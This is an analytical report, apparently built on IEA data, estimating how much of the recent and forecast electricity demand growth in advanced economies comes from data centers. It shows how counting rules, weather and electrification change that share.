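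The share depends most on the US figure. At the low end, it would be 28% if data centers added 40 TWh in the US and 5 TWh in other advanced economies. At the high end, it would be 39% if emerging economies accounted for only 10 of the 70 TWh and total growth in advanced economies was 154 TWh. Total growth could be that low because "almost 20%" of world growth could mean 19%.

Outside the United States, data centers accounted for about 7 of the 71 TWh of demand growth, or a tenth. The share for the whole group is therefore an average of the United States, where data centers accounted for half of the growth, and many other countries where they mostly accounted for little, with Ireland the main exception.

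Electric vehicles and heat pumps added about 20 TWh in the United States and the EU combined, and perhaps 25 TWh in all advanced economies. The latter is about 15% of the group's demand growth, or half as much as data centers added. Worldwide, transport supplied over 10% of growth in 2025, according to the IEA, or more than 80 TWh, which exceeds the 70 TWh from data centers. Much of the difference from advanced economies is due to China's large and fast-growing fleet of electric vehicles.

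### The estimate for 2025-2030

If advanced economies supply a fifth of the world growth in electricity demand in the IEA's February forecast, they will add about 1,080 TWh by 2030, or 216 TWh a year. The IEA's latest update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, forecasts that world demand will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. A fifth of that increase is 420 TWh, or 210 TWh a year, which is close to the February figure.

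| Growth in data center use, 2025-2030 | TWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 198 to 213 | IEA, "almost half" to half of US growth |
| European Union | 35 to 40 | IEA projection for Europe, scaled down |
| Japan | 20 to 25 | OCCTO and IEA forecasts |
| Australia | about 10 | AEMO forecast for the main grid |
| All other advanced economies | 15 to 25 | Rough guess |
| Total | 278 to 313 | |

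Two sources give some support to the figure for Japan. OCCTO expects large new data centers to add about 20 TWh between fiscal 2026 and 2030. The IEA expected data centers to account for more than half of Japan's growth, according to ERRA's *IEA Report*, a summary from an association of energy regulators. Half of the roughly 50 TWh the IEA now expects Japan to add would be 25 TWh.

The world total again gives a lower figure. Data centers worldwide would add 465 TWh of demand between 2025 and 2030. If they account for 5% of demand growth in emerging economies, as the IEA estimated in 2025, they would add about 216 TWh there, leaving 249 TWh for advanced economies. But the IEA rounded its estimate to "around 5%", and at 4% the remainder would be 292 TWh.

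A reasonable central estimate is that data centers account for about 280 TWh, or 26%, of the growth in electricity demand across advanced economies. The range is 249 to 313 TWh, or 23% to 29%.

That range reflects only uncertainty about how to divide the IEA's central projection among countries. The projection itself could be off by more. If advanced economies had the same share of global data center growth in the IEA's other cases, and all other demand grew as forecast, data centers would account for 12% of the group's demand growth in the Headwinds Case and 37% in the Lift-Off Case. Recent evidence from the United States makes the Headwinds Case much less likely than the Lift-Off Case.

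### Why the share falls from a third to a quarter

The group's share is a weighted average of the US share and the share everywhere else:

group share = (US part of growth × US data center share) + (other countries' part × their data center share)

2025: (56% × 50%) + (44% × 10%) = 32%

2025-2030: (39% × 50%) + (61% × 10%) = 26%

The data center shares are the same in both lines, but the group's share falls because the IEA expects demand to grow faster in the EU and the smaller economies, where data centers account for a much smaller part of the growth.

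Data centers contribute very little to the acceleration in the forecast. They added 52 TWh in 2025 and would add an average of 56 TWh a year through 2030. All other uses added about 108 TWh in 2025 and would have to add 160 TWh a year. If they kept growing only as fast as in 2025, total growth through 2030 would be 820 TWh instead of 1,080 TWh, and data centers' share of that growth would stay at about a third.

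So the data center share could be well above a quarter in 2030 even if companies build no more data centers than the IEA expects, for example because Europeans buy fewer electric cars.

### How the counting rule changes the share

Analysts can get very different shares from the same estimate of 52 TWh. The table changes one rule at a time.

| Counting rule | Data centers added, TWh | Total growth, TWh | Share |
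|---|---|---|---|
| Net growth, 2024-2025 | 52 | 160 | 32% |
| Before efficiency savings | 52 | 290 | 18% |
| Weather adjusted | 52 | 110 | 47% |
| Weather and leap day adjusted | 52 | 137 | 38% |
| Base year 2023 | 76 | 356 | 21% |
| Base year 2021 | about 130 | about 160 | about 80% |
| Grid electricity only | 47 | 155 | 30% |
| Without Mexico and Türkiye | 52 | 150 | 35% |

Net growth in electricity demand is the increase that remains after efficiency savings. The IEA's 2019 study implies that these savings reduced demand growth in advanced economies by about 1.3 percentage points a year, or 130 TWh on demand of 10,000 TWh. If savings continued at that pace in 2025, the increase before savings was about 290 TWh, and data centers accounted for 18% of it.

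Both figures are correct. The 32% is data centers' share of the growth that power companies had to supply, while the 18% is their share of everything that pushed demand up. The 18% is slightly unfair to the other uses and very unfair to data centers, because the 52 TWh already reflects data centers' own efficiency gains. According to the IEA, the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Nobody can sensibly calculate what data centers would have used without those gains, since companies would have run far fewer tasks.

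Cold and hot weather added roughly 22 TWh to demand in the United States in 2025, 8 TWh in the EU, 9 TWh in Canada and perhaps 13 TWh in Japan. Removing this total of about 50 TWh raises data centers' share of demand growth to nearly half, since their electricity use depends much less on the weather. But 2025 was also one day shorter than 2024, which reduced the group's demand by about 27 TWh. Any correction for weather should also account for the missing day, which brings the share to 38%.

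The Japanese and Canadian corrections are weak, and the US one covers only households. More weather effects are likely. The IEA's July release, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, warns that weather could change demand significantly.

The choice of starting year has the largest effect on data centers' share. Advanced economies added about 196 TWh of demand in 2024, of which data centers probably accounted for only about 24 TWh, two-thirds of it in the United States. Over the two years from 2023, data centers' share is therefore 21%.

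Measured from 2021, data centers account for about 80% of net demand growth. Total demand was almost the same in 2024 as in 2021, so nearly all the net growth came in 2025, while data centers grew throughout. The estimate that data centers added 130 TWh assumes that their use in the US rose steadily between 2018 and 2023, and the figure for total demand growth could easily be wrong by 50 TWh. If total growth were 110 TWh, the data center share would be above 100%. This is possible because European industry used much less electricity in 2025 than in 2021, but such a high share would reflect the energy crisis more than data center growth.

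For illustration only, the table treats 5 TWh of the 2025 growth in data centers' electricity use as supplied by on-site plants. With that assumption, counting only grid electricity changes the data center share by just two percentage points.

By 2030 the effect could be much larger, because on-site gas plants might generate 66 to 118 TWh a year for data centers, mostly in the United States. If all of that were new and in advanced economies, data centers would account for 17% to 21% of growth in grid electricity, compared with 26% of growth in all electricity. The IEA notes that most data centers prefer a grid connection, so the effect may well be smaller. Rooftop solar, as in Australia, instead raises data centers' share of grid growth.

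Excluding Mexico and Türkiye makes little difference for 2025. Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom together added about 35 of the 50 TWh that came from outside the United States and the EU, while Korea's demand was flat. That leaves around 15 TWh for Mexico, Türkiye and eight smaller countries. The table is based on the assumption that Mexico and Türkiye added 10 TWh, hardly any of it from data centers.

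They matter more in the forecast. Advanced economies other than the United States and the EU would add 359 TWh by 2030, of which Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom account for about 165 TWh. The other ten countries would add roughly 190 TWh, or 18% of the growth across all advanced economies. The annex to the IEA's report has no separate rows for Mexico or Türkiye, but its regional totals are large enough to include this growth. Demand would grow by 124 TWh in Europe outside the EU and by 244 TWh in the Americas outside the United States, though those totals also include emerging economies such as Ukraine and Brazil.

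If Mexico and Türkiye accounted for 100 TWh of the 190 TWh, excluding them would raise data centers' share from 26% to about 29%. It is reasonable to exclude them when explaining why demand stopped stagnating, because much of their growth comes from rising incomes and many homes getting their first air conditioner.

The data center share is about a fifth to two-fifths. The most useful single figure for 2025 is 32%, but the weather that year was unusual. The 21% share since 2023 is a better guide to the recovery so far, though it starts from a year when European industry was at its weakest.

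All these figures measure electricity used inside data centers, not the total electricity demand that AI causes. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, mostly in advanced economies and especially the United States. The electricity portion of that increase would appear in the figures for offices, factories and homes.

### Electricity's share of final energy use

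Electricity's share of final energy use has stagnated just above 20% in the United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand, and between 25% and 30% in Japan, according to the IEA. This suggests that electrification did not cause much of the recent growth in electricity demand, since it should have raised that share.

The evidence for the EU is less clear. RTE finds that electricity's share of energy use there has risen by three percentage points since 2015, but electricity use did not grow, so the share rose because the use of other energy fell. This can happen when drivers buy electric cars, but also when a gas-burning factory closes.

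A flat share doesn't prove that nobody is switching to electricity, for two reasons. Electric equipment usually needs less energy for the same job, so replacing a fuel adds less to electricity use than it removes from fuel use. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 21 of them electricity, and drivers replace 10 units of petrol with 3 units of electricity:

(21 + 3) ÷ (100 − 10 + 3) = 26%

A tenth of the country's energy use has switched to electricity, but electricity's share has risen by only five percentage points. The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* partly addresses this problem. Evans reports that it focuses strongly on "useful energy" for the first time. Useful energy, such as the heat in a room or the motion of a car, is what remains after losses in the equipment, and electricity makes up a larger share of it than of energy use.

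Electricity's share also changes little from year to year. If the 25 TWh that electric vehicles and heat pumps added in 2025 replaced three times as much energy from fuel, it raised the share by less than 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, a one-point gain would take more than ten years, and more efficient lighting and appliances could cancel it.

The flat share rules out a large electrification effect so far, at least in the United States. Data centers there used about 76 TWh in 2018 and about 230 TWh in 2025, and none of that replaced a fuel. If electricity's share of US energy use was 21% in both years, the share without data centers fell from about 20.7% to 20.1%. Rounding could affect differences this small, but electrification is unlikely to have outpaced efficiency gains in the rest of the economy.

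Japan's share has been flat at a higher level. Japanese households were using less electricity, though the country remained the most electrified of the large advanced economies. China's share doubled in 20 years, so a rapid rise is possible. But much of China's growth came from expanding industry, which rich countries can't easily repeat.

### How far the forecast depends on faster electrification

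The IEA expects electricity's share of total energy use worldwide to rise from 21% to 24% by 2030. Its demand forecasts for the United States and the EU imply similar changes. If total energy use stays the same, the US share would rise from 21% to about 23%, and an EU share of 22% would rise to nearly 25%.

Data centers, air conditioning and new factories would account for most of the forecast increase in US electricity demand. This growth would require little electrification, so the forecast could come true even if sales of electric cars and heat pumps stayed weak.

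For the EU forecast to hold, transport and heat pumps together would have to add at least 130 TWh by 2030, or 26 TWh a year, about three times as much as in 2025. Electricity's share would rise by about half a percentage point a year, compared with 0.3 points a year since 2015, according to RTE.

The energy crisis of 2026 may be speeding up electrification. According to *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026), some countries are electrifying faster because they want to import less fuel, while others are using coal for longer for the same reason. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, told Carbon Brief that the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification (Evans).

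At the COP31 climate talks in November, governments failed to adopt a goal of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035. Meeting it would have required the worldwide share to rise by 1.4 percentage points a year, more than twice the pace the IEA forecasts to 2030.
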